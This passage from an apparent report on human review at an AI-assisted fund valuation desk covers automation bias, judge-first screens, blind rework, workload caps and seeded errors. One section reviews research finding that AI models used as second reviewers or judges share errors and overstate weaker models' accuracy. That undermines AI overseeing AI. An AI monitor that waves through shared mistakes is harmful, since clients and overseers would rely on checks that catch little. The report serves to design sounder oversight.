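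This takes about 4% of the invented desk's 12 hours. Reviewers can also make mistakes when working manually, so they should do this work in a copy of the books. The main doubt is how long the benefit lasts, since the experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes after they had worked manually.

### Holding people accountable for accuracy

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

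What a firm rewards probably influences reviewers more than a memo reminding them of their responsibilities, which is unlikely to achieve much. A reviewer whose appraisal depends on the number of exceptions cleared by 9 p.m. is accountable for speed. To hold reviewers accountable for accuracy, the firm has to measure it, which on most desks means seeding errors and redoing a sample of reviews. Blaming reviewers for individual missed errors would encourage them to escalate everything or hide their mistakes.

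### Asking for a judgement before showing the suggestion

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the first design, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The second showed the suggestion only on request, and the third made people wait 30 seconds for it.

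| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy was the same with and without forcing. Judging first was not significantly better than the other two designs, so the experiment does not show that the order of the steps caused the improvement.

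Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. People found the forcing designs more complex and liked and trusted them slightly less, though the differences in liking and trust were not statistically significant. Across all the designs with AI, the more someone liked or trusted the system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A desk that picks its screens by asking reviewers which they prefer may therefore choose the ones that let the most errors through.

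The experiment's performance measures did not include speed. The 30-second wait alone would add two hours a day across 240 lines, half the time added by the extra minute estimated earlier for forming a view.

Later results are mixed. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested the judge-first design on people writing answers from source documents. The design did not reduce the damage from the AI's mistakes, and people relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write their own answer first, possibly because they had found that step tiring. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing designs did not reduce how much AI recommendations influenced judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

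Its review of earlier work also suggests why drafted explanations often fail. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. On a NAV desk, a suggestion would meet that condition if it linked directly to the share count in the custodian's record, but not if it only offered a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

A more promising design displays the assumptions behind the AI's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, found that this reduced overreliance without adding mental load. For the share consolidation, the screen could state that the explanation assumes the fund now holds 100,000 shares and show beside it that the books record 1,000,000. But a model can leave out the assumption that matters, so for common events the firm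 should write the list of assumptions itself.

This evidence supports the earlier compromise of having reviewers judge first only on the riskiest items. If they type "timing" into the box every time, the desk spends an extra minute on each item for no benefit.

### Blind rework instead of a second signature

Skitka also tested whether a second person helps. Half of the teams in the flight experiment had a co-pilot who was told to help monitor the system. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong directions as people working alone. The co-pilots also had a stack of multiplication problems to do, so they were somewhat like an approver who answers emails while reviewing.

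The approver's time is better spent on blind rework. The approver receives the item and access to the records, but does not see the first reviewer's decision or the software's suggestion, and reaches a separate conclusion. The log then shows whether that conclusion matches the first reviewer's.

Suppose the approver has two hours. That is just enough time to countersign 240 lines at 30 seconds each, or to rework 20 high-impact lines blind at six minutes each. The first reviewer finds 80% of the 6 errors a day, which leaves 1.2. As in the earlier example, an approver who reads the first reviewer's note finds 5% of the remaining errors, and one who works independently finds 70%.

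| Use of the two hours | Missed errors among the lines covered | Found per day |
|---|---|---|
| Countersign all 240 lines | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Blind rework of 20 lines, if they contain one error a day | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Blind rework of 20 lines, if errors are no more common there | 0.1 | 0.07 |

Blind rework finds more and larger errors in both cases. But 70% is optimistic, since both people may struggle with the same hard items. It is also difficult to keep the rework blind. Two colleagues who sit together will discuss an odd price, and once the first says "it's a consolidation", the second's judgment is no longer independent.

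### AI as the second reviewer

A second AI model could rework all 240 lines much faster and more cheaply than a person could. Its agreement with the first model is useful evidence only if it tends to be right when the first is wrong.

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. When a model graded a weaker model's answers, it overstated the weaker model's accuracy because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also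 found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models on choosing the better of two AI responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right 92% of the time on average on one set of 400 pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The paper converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

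equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For three judges, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. On another dataset, about the safety of responses, the three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote only 68%.

Some of these shared errors may be faults in the reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same mistake. Random faults in the reference answers barely changed the correlation among ten weaker models, but those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. A few wrong reference answers would affect the correlation much more among models that are wrong on only 8% of pairs. The true correlation could be lower than 0.56, though probably not near zero.

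To see what this could mean for a NAV desk, suppose each of two models misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If the correlation is 0.56, both miss about 6%:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.06

Switching to a different kind of model may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built to grade work against written criteria, and found that the two kinds tended to be wrong in the same places. Hossain and colleagues got more independence by adding five smaller, weaker models to six leading ones. They write in their summary that such mixed panels were also the most accurate, but their results show this on only one of the two datasets. On the other, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

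None of these tests involved fund records, where a document can often settle the question. A second model with the custodian's statement in front of it may well catch an error that the first model made from the price feed alone. For a NAV desk, separate evidence is probably worth more than a separate supplier. A reasonable set of conditions is:

- the second model gets its documents directly from the source, including some that the first model did not use;
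- it does not see the first model's explanation or the reviewer's decision;
- it may raise an objection, but its agreement never clears an item or shortens a person's check;
- the desk runs both models on the same seeded errors and counts how many both miss.

Under these conditions, a shared blind spot leaves the desk no worse off than before. The drawback is more false alarms, since a model that wrongly flags 2% of correct lines adds nearly five a day.

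### Workload, practice and authority

The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for reviewers to routinely accept the AI's output. If so, better training will not help a reviewer with 100 cases to clear in three hours.

A cap on cases per reviewer gives reviewers enough time to check each one. If a check takes six minutes, a reviewer with three hours can examine at most 30 cases, and fewer if they have other duties. The cap works only if the firm decides in advance how to handle cases above it. The firm can call in trained staff from another team, log the least important cases as unexamined, or delay some funds' valuations. Otherwise reviewers will rush their checks to get through the extra cases while appearing to comply with the cap.

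Rotating reviewers has less evidence behind it. Someone who has cleared the same funds for years knows their custodians' habits, but has also learned which alarms to ignore. A new reviewer will question those habits but, for a few weeks, will miss things the experienced reviewer would have spotted. Moving one group of funds to a new reviewer each quarter, with a week's overlap, keeps most of the knowledge. Cases the two reviewers disagree on that week are worth discussing with the whole desk.

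Reviewers also need practice in building a NAV without the tool. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that people who had worked with the most automated aid had difficulty returning to manual work. If one reviewer a month spends three hours rebuilding a fund's NAV from the custodian's statement and an outside price list, the exercise takes 36 hours a year, or €2,160 at €60 an hour. The reviewer should have to explain any difference from the released NAV. The firm should choose funds with derivatives or recent corporate actions, because repeatedly rebuilding a simple fund's NAV teaches very little.

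Finally, one named reviewer each evening should have the right to delay the release of a NAV without asking permission, and only someone who is not responsible for releasing it on time should be able to overrule them. If nobody has used this right for a year, it may exist only on paper. The firm can test it by planting an error large enough to justify a delay. It should also make clear that a reasonable delay will not count against the reviewer if the price proves correct, because otherwise the next reviewer will let a doubtful price through.

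### When a check finds nothing

If the firm plants 50 errors that already carry a first reviewer's approval and the countersigner finds none of them, there is a good case for abolishing the countersignature. It takes two hours an evening, brings the release closer to the deadline and lets the first reviewer assume that somebody else will catch mistakes. It also gives clients an assurance that the firm now knows is unfounded.

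Clients and regulators want somebody to answer for a wrong NAV, and software can't do that. Having someone sign off 240 exceptions they had no time to examine mainly provides somebody to blame. A named person can instead answer for the tolerances, the test results and the decision to release, without clicking on every exception.

The stronger reply is that people can notice failures nobody planned for. Seeded errors include only the kinds the firm has thought of, so a score of zero does not prove that the reviewer would miss everything else. In another of Skitka's experiments, students using an automated aid still noticed more than half of the six events it failed to announce. They missed 2.4 on average, while students without the aid missed only 0.2. But those students could see the instruments, so the argument applies to reviewers who look at the original records and hardly applies to one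 who sees only a colleague's note.

How much evidence the firm needs depends on which check it wants to remove. If a check finds none of 50 seeded errors, its true detection rate is probably below 6%. In the earlier cost example, review could prevent €2,500 of losses a day, and a first reviewer with an 80% detection rate would leave €500 of that. A countersignature that costs €120 a day would have to prevent 24% of the remaining losses to pay for itself, so missing all 50 seeded errors is enough evidence to remove it.

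A firm should not remove the only human review on the desk if it can repair it. A rubber-stamp review that costs €120 a day breaks even if it catches 4.8% of errors. If reviewers miss all 50 seeded errors, the firm cannot rule out that detection rate, but it could if they missed about 65 in a row. In the same example, a review that catches 80% of errors prevents €2,000 of losses a day and costs €1,000, including delays and wrong corrections. The firm should first give reviewers the time, records and authority they lack, then test them again. If they still find nothing, it can end the check for ten funds, keep reworking a sample, and tell those clients and the SOC 1 auditor what has changed.

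### A redesigned evening for the 100-fund desk

This schedule keeps the hypothetical desk's 12 hours of review, shared by four people between 18:00 and 21:00. The software has grouped the 240 flagged lines into 80 cases and cleared 20 of those cases under rules that expire. Of the remaining 60 cases, 20 involve a new type of asset, depend on a single source or could have a large effect on a NAV.

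| Time | Work | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | Feeds arrive. Software confirms that they are complete, runs the checks, groups the exceptions and clears those that qualify. On most evenings it puts one seeded error in the reviewers' copy of the books. | None |
| 18:00 | Reviewers take the 20 high-impact cases at seven minutes each, entering a likely cause before they see any suggestion. One of them also checks part of a fund by hand for half an hour. | 180 minutes, 10 of them spare |
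| 18:45 | Reviewers take the 40 ordinary cases and the seeded error at six minutes each, with the suggestion's assumptions on the screen. | 260 minutes, 14 of them spare |
| 19:50 | Each high-impact case goes to a different reviewer for blind rework. A second AI model, with its own documents, may add objections. | 120 minutes |
| 20:20 | Reviewers examine funds whose total moved oddly (40 minutes) and the riskiest unflagged prices (30 minutes). | 80 minutes, 10 of them spare |
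| 20:40 | Reviewers settle disagreements, objections and escalations. The named reviewer decides which funds to hold or release with an estimate. | 80 minutes |
| 21:00 | Software confirms that no seeded error remains and that each NAV matches the untouched books. The administrator releases every fund that is not on hold. | None |

The schedule does not include a countersignature, and the morning sample of automatically cleared cases takes time beyond the 12 hours. Software records which documents each reviewer opened.

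On a busier evening, the desk can drop the manual work and the unflagged prices, which frees an hour. That hour and the 34 spare minutes are enough for 15 more ordinary cases, so the cap is 75 cases, or about 19 per reviewer. If the market falls sharply and 300 cases arrive, 12 hours will not be enough, however the desk divides them. The desk then calls in its trained reserves and examines cases in order of their effect on the NAV. It logs any cases it could not examine and holds any fund in which one of them could reach the materiality threshold.
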